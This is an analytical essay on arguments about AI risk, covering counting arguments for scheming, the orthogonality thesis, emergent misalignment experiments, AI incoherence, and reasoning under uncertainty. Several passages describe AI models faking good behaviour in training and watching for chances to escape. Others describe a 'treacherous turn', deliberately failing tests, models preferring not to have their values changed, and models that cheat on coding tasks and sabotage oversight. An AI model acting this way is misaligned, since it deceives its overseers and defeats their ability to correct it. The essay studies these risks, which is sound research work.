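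He also gave reasons for a lower number. A schemer has to work out how to behave and watch for chances to escape, and the extra reasoning could hurt its performance. Until a model understands that it is in training, it has no reason to fake anything, so training will penalise a bad goal whenever that goal lowers the model's reward. Good behaviour might also fail to protect the goal, because training keeps adjusting the model.

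The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that counting "proves" things that are false. They take the case of a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer the problems outside the training set is

19,999^99,999,008.

Almost all networks that fit the 992 training examples fail on everything else, so counting them would lead us to expect training to produce a network that memorises the examples. In practice, networks learn patterns that work on new problems. Researchers have found networks that fit the examples and fail elsewhere by deliberately rewarding failure on new problems, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the counting argument misuses the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility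 when we have no reason to favour any. They put the chance that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith's reply imagines that Bob lives in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday, it is reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. If we then learn that he recently played golf, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, we know that counting the options would have led us to the wrong guess once. That isn't enough to be confident that he avoided the Chinese restaurants. Similarly, the success of neural networks at addition is little evidence about scheming unless someone can identify what about training rules out both memorising and scheming.

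This is a good defence of taking scheming seriously, but it doesn't support any particular number. The addition example is also less reassuring than it looks, because a network can learn a pattern that works on new cases but isn't the one its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right.

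The counting argument depends on both how many bad goals there are for each good one and how strongly training favours good ones. Suppose there are a thousand bad goals for every good one. If training is equally likely to reach each of them, the chance of a good goal is about 0.1%. If training is 100 times as likely to reach a given good goal as a given bad one, the odds are still ten to one against a good goal. If it is 10,000 times as likely, the odds are ten to one in favour. Nobody has measured this ratio. Carlsmith himself warns that counting arguments can go wrong by neglecting how strongly training selects.

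### What to count

Counting also depends on how we describe the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with a puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. A circle contains an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

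| How to draw a random chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | With one point at a corner of the triangle, the other lands on the arc between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles | The point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint | The point lies in a central circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

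Each method treats every possibility as equally likely, but they give different answers because "at random" is undefined until we specify how the chord is chosen. The same problem arises when we treat an AI's possible goals as equally likely. If we list them as paperclips, sand, theorems and human welfare, human welfare has a one in four chance. If we ask only whether the AI will want what its developers intended, the chance that it will is one in two.

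A commenter on the essay objected that the difficulty is smaller for AI than for chords, because friendly goals will be a tiny fraction of the total however we count, unless we deliberately build human values into the description. The essay's author replied that only a vanishing fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are common among intelligent animals because evolution selects for them. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that selects as reliably for not killing people.

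Both of them accepted that counting provides some evidence. It shows that friendliness is unlikely to arise by luck, so anyone who expects it must expect training to produce it. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares hold that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related complaint, that they support this claim with an analogy to evolution rather than a theory that data could refute. There is now a fair amount of data on what trained models prefer and do.

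### Values learned along with knowledge

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the philosopher and systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues that orthogonality doesn't apply to language models, because they learn both their values and their knowledge from human writing. If someone asks a model to finish the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will choose a word like "wrong", since that is how people would finish it. For the same reason, he says, a model that designs a paperclip factory will never propose human flesh as a raw material.

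Heylighen adds that intelligence needs values to narrow down its options. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possible 500-word answers, far too many to compare. A mind has to ignore nearly all of them, and he thinks it uses values to determine which ones are relevant.

This is a good reason to expect a language model's values to start out fairly close to human ones. The argument about relevance supports a weaker conclusion, because a paperclip maximiser could also learn which options to ignore from experience of what makes paperclips. Human writing also includes many murderers, swindlers and tyrants, and a model has to learn how they talk to predict it well.

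In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor takes a position between Heylighen's and Yudkowsky's. She argues that values change as intelligence grows but don't all converge. One reason is that goals depend on concepts. An agent that wants paperclips must decide what counts as a paperclip, and its concept of a paperclip may fit badly into the physics it later discovers. Another is that consistent preferences take a lot of computation. A weak agent can't work out everything its preferences imply, while a strong agent with inconsistent preferences would lose out to anyone who exploited the inconsistency. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* builds on her essay and criticizes the paperclip example for its unstated assumption that a dumb goal would survive unlimited reflection.

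Taylor guesses that intelligence nearly determines an agent's values, though she admits it is unclear what question this guess answers. Even if she is right, people might not be safe. As Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on her essay, alignment seems as important as ever as long as superintelligences can end up with different values, only some of which we could accept.

### Preferences that grow more consistent

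Taylor's argument implies that more capable systems should have more consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested something close to this on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, swapping the order to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

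They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. When answering freely, the larger models were also more likely to choose the outcome they had ranked highest, and did so more than 60% of the time.

More capable models have more consistent preferences, which counts against the claim that the goals of the systems people build are unrelated to their capability. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar preferences. We would expect the opposite if training scattered goals widely across the space of possible goals. But the researchers suspect that the models agree because they learned from much the same text, in which case their agreement isn't evidence that intelligence favors particular goals. Testing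 this would require training equally capable models on very different data.

Some of the values the models shared weren't ones a developer would choose. The preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. Larger models had stronger preferences against gaining power by coercion, but also against having their values changed. These findings come from stated preferences, mostly in forced choices between two options, and may not predict well what the models would do with real power.

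### Bad advice about cars

The most surprising evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

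*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect wasn't specific to code. Training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance also produced it. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers produced the effect too. It also appeared in models that had never had safety training, so it can't be only a loss of safety training.

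Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. A model trained on insecure code recovered completely after further training on about 200 harmless examples.

Later studies have repeated the result on other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and asked each model eight open-ended questions, thirty times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. After fine-tuning on good advice on the same subjects, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240. Fine-tuning a larger open model, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial advice raised the rate from zero to 40.7%,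 according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty only lowered the rate to 20–25%.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for text that activated the same internal patterns, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably make a model malicious, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material did. The question-and-answer format or the AI's phrasing could explain the difference. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) hints that the format matters, because it reports the same effect with chemistry answers that people had written on a public forum. The worst-rated answers caused the most misalignment, but even the best-rated ones caused some.

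These experiments support the orthogonality thesis in one respect, because they show that capability clearly doesn't keep a model's values good. Training on a few thousand examples can turn a helpful model into a malicious one, though it is very unlikely to change the model's general ability much. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually got worse the more thoroughly a model had learned its narrow task. The text a model learns from isn't enough to guarantee decent values either, though Heylighen hopes it is, because the model also learns about villains from that text.

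But the results fit badly with the idea that training produces random goals. Countless strange goals are compatible with writing insecure code, yet the models took on a character familiar from human stories, with values that tend to go together in people. If that pattern holds for stronger systems, their bad goals may be easier to recognise than those of a paperclip maximiser. Researchers chose the questions, though, and questions about robbing banks or ruling the world are more likely to reveal human vices than an interest in paperclips. They also chose the harmful data, so the 17% to 35% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary training goes wrong. Wang and colleagues studied a more realistic case, models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, and found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad malice.

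### Wrong goals or no steady goal

The classic risk argument is about a system that pursues the wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked whether models fail in that way or just inconsistently. They gave models the same task at least thirty times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

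Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it always picks the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The study measures incoherence as variance divided by total error.

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, models became less coherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked the same question about being disconnected repeatedly, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time. Larger models in one family were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable goal.

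This is compatible with the finding that preferences become more consistent, because choosing between two outcomes is a short and easy task. It is also weaker evidence against dangerous goals than it sounds, because incoherence is measured as a share of the error. If one model's error is 40, of which 30 is bias, and a better model's error is 8, of which 4 is bias, incoherence has doubled from 25% to 50%, even though bias and the rest of the error have both shrunk. Half of the better model's error is still consistent, which could matter if the stakes were high enough.

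The tasks also had clear right answers, so the models' training had mostly rewarded what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that when a developer rewards the wrong thing, more capable models will get closer to what was rewarded, so most of their remaining error will come from the gap between the reward and what the developer intended. The models in the study are also well behind the best models of late 2026, which can work steadily for far longer. I would therefore lower my credence in a single-minded paperclip maximiser a little because of this study, but hardly change my credence in capable systems that reliably pursue a badly chosen reward.

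## Whether uncertainty rules out confident dismissal

The evidence about both claims is incomplete. Estimates of the returns to research effort fall on both sides of 1, and philosophers have neither proved the orthogonality thesis nor disproved it. Some people conclude that nobody is entitled to ignore either claim. Their argument has two premises:

1. Nobody has decisively refuted the claim that there will be a fast takeoff, or the orthogonality thesis.
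2. If nobody has decisively refuted a claim, it is overconfident to give it a near-zero credence.

If both premises are true, it is a mistake to confidently dismiss either a fast takeoff or the orthogonality thesis. Confident dismissal here means giving a claim a credence so low that it plays no part in one's planning.

The first premise is true of most versions of the two claims, although Toby Ord's result about generation times comes close to refuting a literal vertical line. The second premise is harder to defend.

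### A one-in-a-million chance

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander has argued for something like the second premise in several blog posts. In Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), he answered the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had written that a $1,000 donation to AI safety research might reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 10^-17 or by only about 10^-66, and that nobody could tell which. Alexander replied that "nothing is ever 10^-66". He multiplied rough probabilities for an absurd story in which a researcher meets a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb in quick succession, while a presidential election ends in a tie and he wins the lottery for the second time running. The result was about ten times as large as 10^-66.

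Some things do have probabilities that small. The chance that a well-shuffled pack of cards is in any particular order is about 10^-68, and we can trust that number because we understand shuffling much better than anyone understands AI research.

In "On Overconfidence", published on Slate Star Codex the following week, Alexander discussed less extreme numbers. A calculator of AI risk offered 0.01% as its lowest probability of dangerous superintelligence within a century, and some readers complained that this was too high. One of them put the chance of even human-level AI this century at one in a million or less. In experiments with true-or-false questions, however, people who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time, and people who gave themselves a one-in-a-million chance of error were wrong about 5% of the time. To justify a one-in-a-million estimate about AI, someone would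 have to be able to make a million equally hard forecasts and get only about one wrong.

Anyone who gives human-level AI this century a tiny probability must give each route to it a probability at least as small. Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce extraordinarily gifted scientists, and a 1% chance that they would then build human-level AI this century. That route alone has a probability of one in ten thousand, a hundred times the one in a million that the reader allowed for all routes together.

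This argument is convincing against a credence of one in a million, and the reader's figure looks even less plausible now that AI does a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. But the argument doesn't support a credence of 5%, or even 1%. Someone who puts a fast takeoff at 0.5% has to be right in about 199 of 200 such judgments, which is difficult but far from absurd.

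### When the argument may be flawed

A more precise reason to avoid tiny probabilities comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. When a report calculates that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, the figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

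Suppose that Daniel has an argument that scarce computing power will prevent software alone from compressing years of AI progress into months. If the argument is sound, the chance of such a compression is 0.1%. He thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and he would give the compression 20% if it were. His credence should be

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.021.

That is about 2%, or twenty times the probability he argued for. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that he has made a mistake.

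Mistakes are common even in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. They distinguish errors in calculation from errors in the model and errors in the underlying theory. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactivity was heating the Earth.

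An argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculations are all good enough. If Daniel gives 0.8 to his theory of how research works, 0.8 to his model if the theory is right, and 0.94 to his calculations, the probability that all three hold is about 0.6. That leaves a 40% chance of a flaw, which raises his credence to about 8%.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Credence if flawed: 1% | Credence if flawed: 20% | Credence if flawed: 50% |
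|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 40% | 0.5% | 8.1% | 20.1% |

Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own paper. They raise a report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a million to account for possible errors. Even if there were a 90% chance that this revision was wrong, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

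Daniel can bring his credence back down by finding a second argument. If it also implies 0.1%, has a 10% chance of being flawed and is independent of the first, the chance that both are flawed is only 1% and his credence falls to 0.3%. If the two share an assumption, so that the second has a 50% chance of being flawed if the first is, his credence is about 1.1%. Physicists used independent arguments to show that the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate, and that if it didn't, similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that we can still see. Sceptics about takeoff have several arguments too, but some of these overlap. For instance, in two of his objections, Thorstad argues that each further gain will take more resources than the last.

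### Where the 20% comes from

The 20% is the weakest number in Daniel's calculation. He could estimate the chance of a flaw from how often similar arguments have failed, but he has no such record for what happens after they fail. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that this is the hardest term to estimate.

They answer that a low figure also needs support. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. If the safety report had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it too bold to assume this without further argument.

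That seems too harsh, because a mistake in a safety report doesn't make a harmless machine dangerous. Their own main example shows this. Before an earlier collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory started up, physicists considered whether it might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning: the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, since nobody could have observed its destruction. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk was less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion was true despite the flaw in the argument.

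The 20% should therefore be the credence Daniel would have if he forgot this one argument and kept everything else he knows. That figure is reasonable for the claim that years of progress will fit into months, because most estimates of r for AI are above 1 and the pace at Anthropic seems to have doubled. But it is much too high for a takeoff from human level to far beyond it within days, because training would still take time even if Daniel's argument about computing power failed. He might therefore keep his credence in such a takeoff at 0.1% whether or not the argument is sound. In that case, possible errors in the argument don't affect his credence, and a near-zero credence can be reasonable.

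Dismissing the orthogonality thesis is harder to justify. Suppose a philosopher is 90% sure she has proved that every sufficiently intelligent mind must be good. If her proof fails, she has few other reasons to doubt that a superintelligence with bad goals is possible, so she might then give the weak form of the thesis a 90% chance. Her overall credence in it should therefore be 10% × 90%, or 9%. For that credence to be as low as 0.1%, she would have to be about 99.9% sure of an argument about every possible mind, in a field where experts disagree about most of the premises.

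### Who has to prove what

Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with people who predict an intelligence explosion. It isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that the evidence doesn't rule it out. Until they offer many excellent reasons, he says, "it is appropriate to place low credence in the singularity hypothesis". He bases this on a low prior, so the argument is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, not a special rule of debate.

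With a prior of 0.1%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the credence only to about 2%, and reaching 50% would take a ratio of about 1,000. With a prior of 10%, the same evidence with a ratio of 20 raises the credence to 69%. So people with the same evidence can disagree about whether the burden of proof has been met only because they started with different priors.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that the prior should be higher. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he says that predicting AI will transform the world within a few decades is less extraordinary than it sounds. Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022) gives some of his reasons. The simplest extrapolations of economic growth imply a singularity, or at least a new and faster kind of growth, this century. Robin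 Hanson expects AI of the usual kind to take longer, but he also predicts an economic explosion, caused by computer emulations of human brains. Karnofsky adds that there are almost no specific arguments that transformative AI will arrive after 2100.

This is a good answer to the objection that we need extraordinary evidence to expect AI that can automate research. It gives less support to a fast takeoff, which might not follow even if such AI arrives. Extrapolation is also a risky way to set a prior, since the same kind of curve once implied that the world's population would become infinite in November 2026. Still, even Thorstad argues only for low credence in an intelligence explosion, not near-zero credence.

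### Too many unrefuted claims

Nobody has decisively refuted the claim that AI progress will stop in 2031, or the same claim about any other year up to 2100. These seventy claims can't each have a probability of 5%, because at most one can be true and their probabilities would add up to 350%. Compatible claims can each have a probability of 5%, but if we gave that much to a thousand unrefuted predictions, we would expect about fifty of them to come true. So the second premise can't be right if "near-zero" means anything below 5%, and even a minimum of 1% would be too high for most unrefuted claims.

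Alexander accepts that many claims deserve tiny probabilities. He compares a hypothesis to a red patch on a dartboard. Even a bad player can be confident of missing a patch that covers a millionth of the board. "An intelligence explosion will begin on a Tuesday in March 2031" is a very small patch. "Years of AI progress will fit into months once AI does the research" is much bigger, because it leaves open the date, the method and the company.

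The claim also has evidence in its favour, including the estimates of r and the measured speedup at Anthropic, which is enough to distinguish it from an arbitrary prediction. A near-zero credence is therefore unreasonable because of this evidence and the real chance that the arguments against the claim are flawed, rather than because the claim hasn't been refuted, which counts for little on its own.

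### Long chains and one-sided effort

Many sceptics distrust the case for a fast takeoff because it has so many steps. It requires that AI takes over nearly all of AI research, the returns are above 1, computing power for experiments doesn't run short, better software leads to greater abilities, and nobody intervenes. If each of these five steps has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of 0.59. If each step's probability is 0.7 instead, the conclusion's falls to 0.17.

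Vague words make this worse. Someone may agree that AI can "do AI research", thinking of writing code and running experiments, and then accept a later step in the argument that is true only if AI also chooses good research directions. Each step is true under some meaning of the phrase, but there may be no single meaning that makes them all true. This mistake is more likely when people apply old concepts to new systems, since many of the original arguments about takeoff assumed AI programs very unlike today's language models.

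Breaking a claim into steps can also make its probability look too low. People hesitate to give any single step more than 90%, and ten steps at 90% multiply to about 35%, even if every step is practically certain. The steps may also leave out other ways to reach the conclusion. For example, if computing power for experiments ran short, AI could still speed up progress by helping to design better chips, although that wouldn't be a takeoff through software alone.

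Another reason for distrust is that the two sides put in unequal effort. People who find an intelligence explosion plausible may spend years developing arguments for it, while most people who find it silly work on something else. A newcomer then finds detailed arguments on one side and offhand dismissals on the other, whichever side is right. Suppose believers had a 0.9 chance of producing an impressive set of arguments if the claim is true and a 0.8 chance if it is false. The existence of those arguments would then favor the claim by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

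This is a good reason not to be impressed by the number of arguments, but it doesn't show that any particular one is wrong. It should move a newcomer's credence back towards what it was before she heard the arguments, not towards zero. The objection is also weaker than it used to be, because economists and philosophers have now developed the sceptical side in detail, and the chess engine developers whose records helped to estimate r weren't trying to prove anything about an intelligence explosion.

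### A parallel with the problem of evil

Suppose a child dies in terrible pain and nobody can think of any greater good that required it. Many philosophers consider such cases evidence against a perfectly good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that humans understand so little that failing to see a justifying reason doesn't show there isn't one.

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher argues that Bostrom makes a similar argument. Some of Bostrom's critics propose testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only after it has repeatedly behaved well. Bostrom answers that an unfriendly AI could behave well until it was too strong to stop, which he calls a "treacherous turn". Both replies appeal to a mind far greater than ours to reject the inference from how things seem to how they are.

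The usual objection to sceptical theism is that its doubt extends to ordinary moral decisions. If we know so little about what justifies suffering, someone who finds an injured child in the woods can't rule out that calling an ambulance would prevent some greater good. Danaher sees a similar problem for Bostrom. A deceptive AI could also fail tests on purpose to hide its abilities, so for all we know, an existing system is already doing it. If this is absurd, Bostrom should revise his idea and we can go on relying on careful tests. If it is correct, we should worry even more than Bostrom does and stop AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions, but he thinks the debate gives too much weight to outlandish scenarios that are merely possible.

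We don't have to accept either conclusion, because tests can be weak evidence without being worthless. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that an AI is deceptive, and that a safe AI would pass a set of tests 99% of the time and a deceptive one 66%. If the AI passes, she should lower her estimate to about 18%. Passing better tests would lower it further.

Danaher is criticizing the treacherous turn, not the general argument from uncertainty, but his criticism is a useful warning about both. If "for all we know, progress could suddenly accelerate" were a reason to expect acceleration, "for all we know, progress could suddenly stop" would be an equally good reason to expect a stop. Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection, that their reasoning would rule out even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible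 way for a dropped pencil to do that, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. Fast takeoff is different because people can describe how it would happen and measure parts of the process.

### Confident believers and confident optimists

The correction for possible errors also lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument gives a fast takeoff 99%, has a 40% chance of being flawed, and would leave a credence of 20% if it were. Then the credence should be

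0.99 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 ≈ 0.67.

Anyone who uses uncertainty to criticise a credence of 0.1% in a fast takeoff should be equally critical of a credence of 99%. Uncertainty does less to undermine high confidence in the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. If the argument for it supports a credence of 99.9% but has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the other evidence alone would support 80%, the overall credence is still about 99%. Doubt about an argument moves a credence towards whatever the remaining evidence supports, which needn't be near 50%.

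Uncertainty isn't a reason to assume that AI will be safe. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody had foreseen the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that "we should take the plunge". In his Astral Codex Ten reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander summarises the fallacy as inferring that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen.

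Alexander imagines that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that would hardly be a reason to relax. We could list a hundred possibilities, such as that the aliens are scientists, missionaries or long dead, or that they will kill everyone. That wouldn't make the probability of their killing everyone 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely and we could make the list as long as we liked. Past cases don't settle how risky AI is. About a hundred major inventions haven't wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero, but Alexander replies that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, which suggests a risk near 100%.

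Cowen has a better point when he says that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which many things work together, so people who argue about AI for long enough tend to become pessimistic. That is a reason to trust pessimistic arguments less, but it doesn't make a good outcome likely. As a commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen* noted, radical uncertainty should make both optimists and pessimists more moderate.

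Alexander's own rule for complete uncertainty has a problem. He says that if we know nothing about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", we should give it 50%. But someone who knew nothing about takeoff couldn't give 50% each to a fast takeoff, a gradual one and none at all. The answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, as it does with the random chord in a circle.

### Low credence and suspended judgement

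A person might respond to the question about bloxors by refusing to pick a number. Philosophers represent this attitude with an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose Ana thinks the evidence about self-sustaining acceleration through software supports any probability from 5% to 50%. This doesn't mean her credence is 27.5%, the middle of the range. If she then hears the same laboratory announcement as Maria, with a likelihood ratio of 3, she updates both ends of her range, to 14% and 75%.

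People who say "nobody can know" whether AI takeoff will be fast often plan as if the probability were zero. That is inconsistent, because suspending judgement can lead to different decisions from dismissing the claim. Suppose a precaution would save $100 million if takeoff were fast. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 3% chance expects the precaution to save $3 million, so they should pay $2 million for it but not $10 million. Someone who gives it a 0.01% chance expects to save $10,000 and should refuse at either price.

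Before the announcement, Ana's expected saving is anywhere from $5 million to $50 million, so the precaution is worth its cost on some of her probabilities but not on others. A discount of $1 million doesn't change this, although any discount would persuade someone who was exactly indifferent. A commenter on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, a post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, calls this "insensitivity to mild sweetening" and considers it a serious obstacle to deciding by expected value. It is an obstacle, but only when the cost falls within Ana's range of expected savings. If the precaution cost $4 million, it would be worth taking on all her probabilities, and if it cost $60 million, on none of them.

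### Small probabilities and large stakes

Whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much it would cost to prepare. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths adds 1,000 expected deaths and deserves some attention, while the same extra chance of a house fire does not. Governments spend large sums assessing the risk of asteroid impacts, although Ord and colleagues put the yearly probability of a very large one at about one in a billion.

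Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on monitoring AI companies and preparing for an emergency, and this would prevent a loss of $1 trillion in one out of every ten fast takeoffs. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 1%. Daniel, who puts the probability at 2%, should support it even though he thinks a fast takeoff almost certainly won't happen. If the same protection cost $10 billion, the probability would have to be above 10%, and Daniel should oppose it. The argument from uncertainty can move someone from 0.01% to 2%, which is enough to justify cheap precautions, but justifying expensive ones requires evidence that a fast takeoff is likely.

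Critics sometimes compare all such reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You think he is almost certainly lying. But he can always promise more, and if the reward is large enough, its expected value exceeds that of your wallet however little you trust him. Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain 10^52 human lives. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being right, then reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point saves

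10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30

lives in expectation. No ordinary charity could compete with that, and it hardly matters how weak the evidence is that a particular project would reduce the risk at all.

Chappell accepts part of this reasoning. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes him as saying that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes establishes high stakes in expectation". In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, he suggests that a low estimate of the stakes requires near-zero credence in every model that makes them vastly higher. The arithmetic is correct. If 10^10 lives are at stake under one model and 10^16 under another, giving the second only 1% still makes the expected number about 10^14. But the 1% needs evidence. The mugger can add zeros to his promise without giving any evidence, and if every unrefuted story got 1%, the most extravagant one would determine the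 expected stakes.

One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Danaher suggests that a 5% or 10% risk to humanity's existence may be enough to take seriously, but not an infinitesimal one. But a fixed threshold is easy to get around. If a government ignored every risk below one in 10,000, a company could divide a project with a 1% chance of disaster into 200 stages, each with a risk of one in 20,000, and get permission for all of them.

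Most people who worry about AI don't rely on such tiny probabilities. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that AI safety workers, when asked for the chance of human extinction in the next decade, gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and never one in a sextillion. Those figures may be much too high, but they are ordinary probabilities that evidence can support or undermine. The argument doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future people either. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies means eight million expected deaths, and a measure that removed a tenth of that risk would save 800,000 lives in expectation.

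## Putting the two credences together

In the classic risk argument, one system both goes through a fast takeoff and has dangerous goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce this argument to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but object that "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

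### Two meanings of "intelligence"

They argue that "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence, like a human's but greater, and that a being with it could ask whether its goals were worth having. In the second premise, the word means instrumental rationality, which takes the goal as given.

Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence in both premises, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because people do revise their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that doing so was a waste of a life. If it means instrumental rationality in both, the loss of control becomes doubtful. A Go program is superhuman at finding moves, but it is harmless because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to notice that it can't win if someone switches it off,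 or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system capable of those thoughts couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström replies by considering four ways a superintelligence might keep a bad goal. First, it might be unable to reflect on its goals, but people can do this, so the definition of superintelligence rules that out. Second, it might adopt a better goal and not act on it, but an AI's goals are whatever it acts towards. Third, it might be able to reflect but not do so. Häggström expects it to reflect often on its means and sometimes on its final goals, though how often may depend on its design. Fourth, it might reflect and keep its goal. He thinks this would usually happen, because it would judge any replacement by the goal it already has.

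So the Go player can consider every thought Müller and Cannon mention, but it needn't conclude that every one is true. If "bad" means fewer wins at Go, it will correctly conclude that killing everyone isn't bad. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if a system switched for this reason, its goal had always been to make paperclips until something worthier came along, not simply to make paperclips. He admits that this answer is partly circular, since it assumes that a system can stably want only paperclips.

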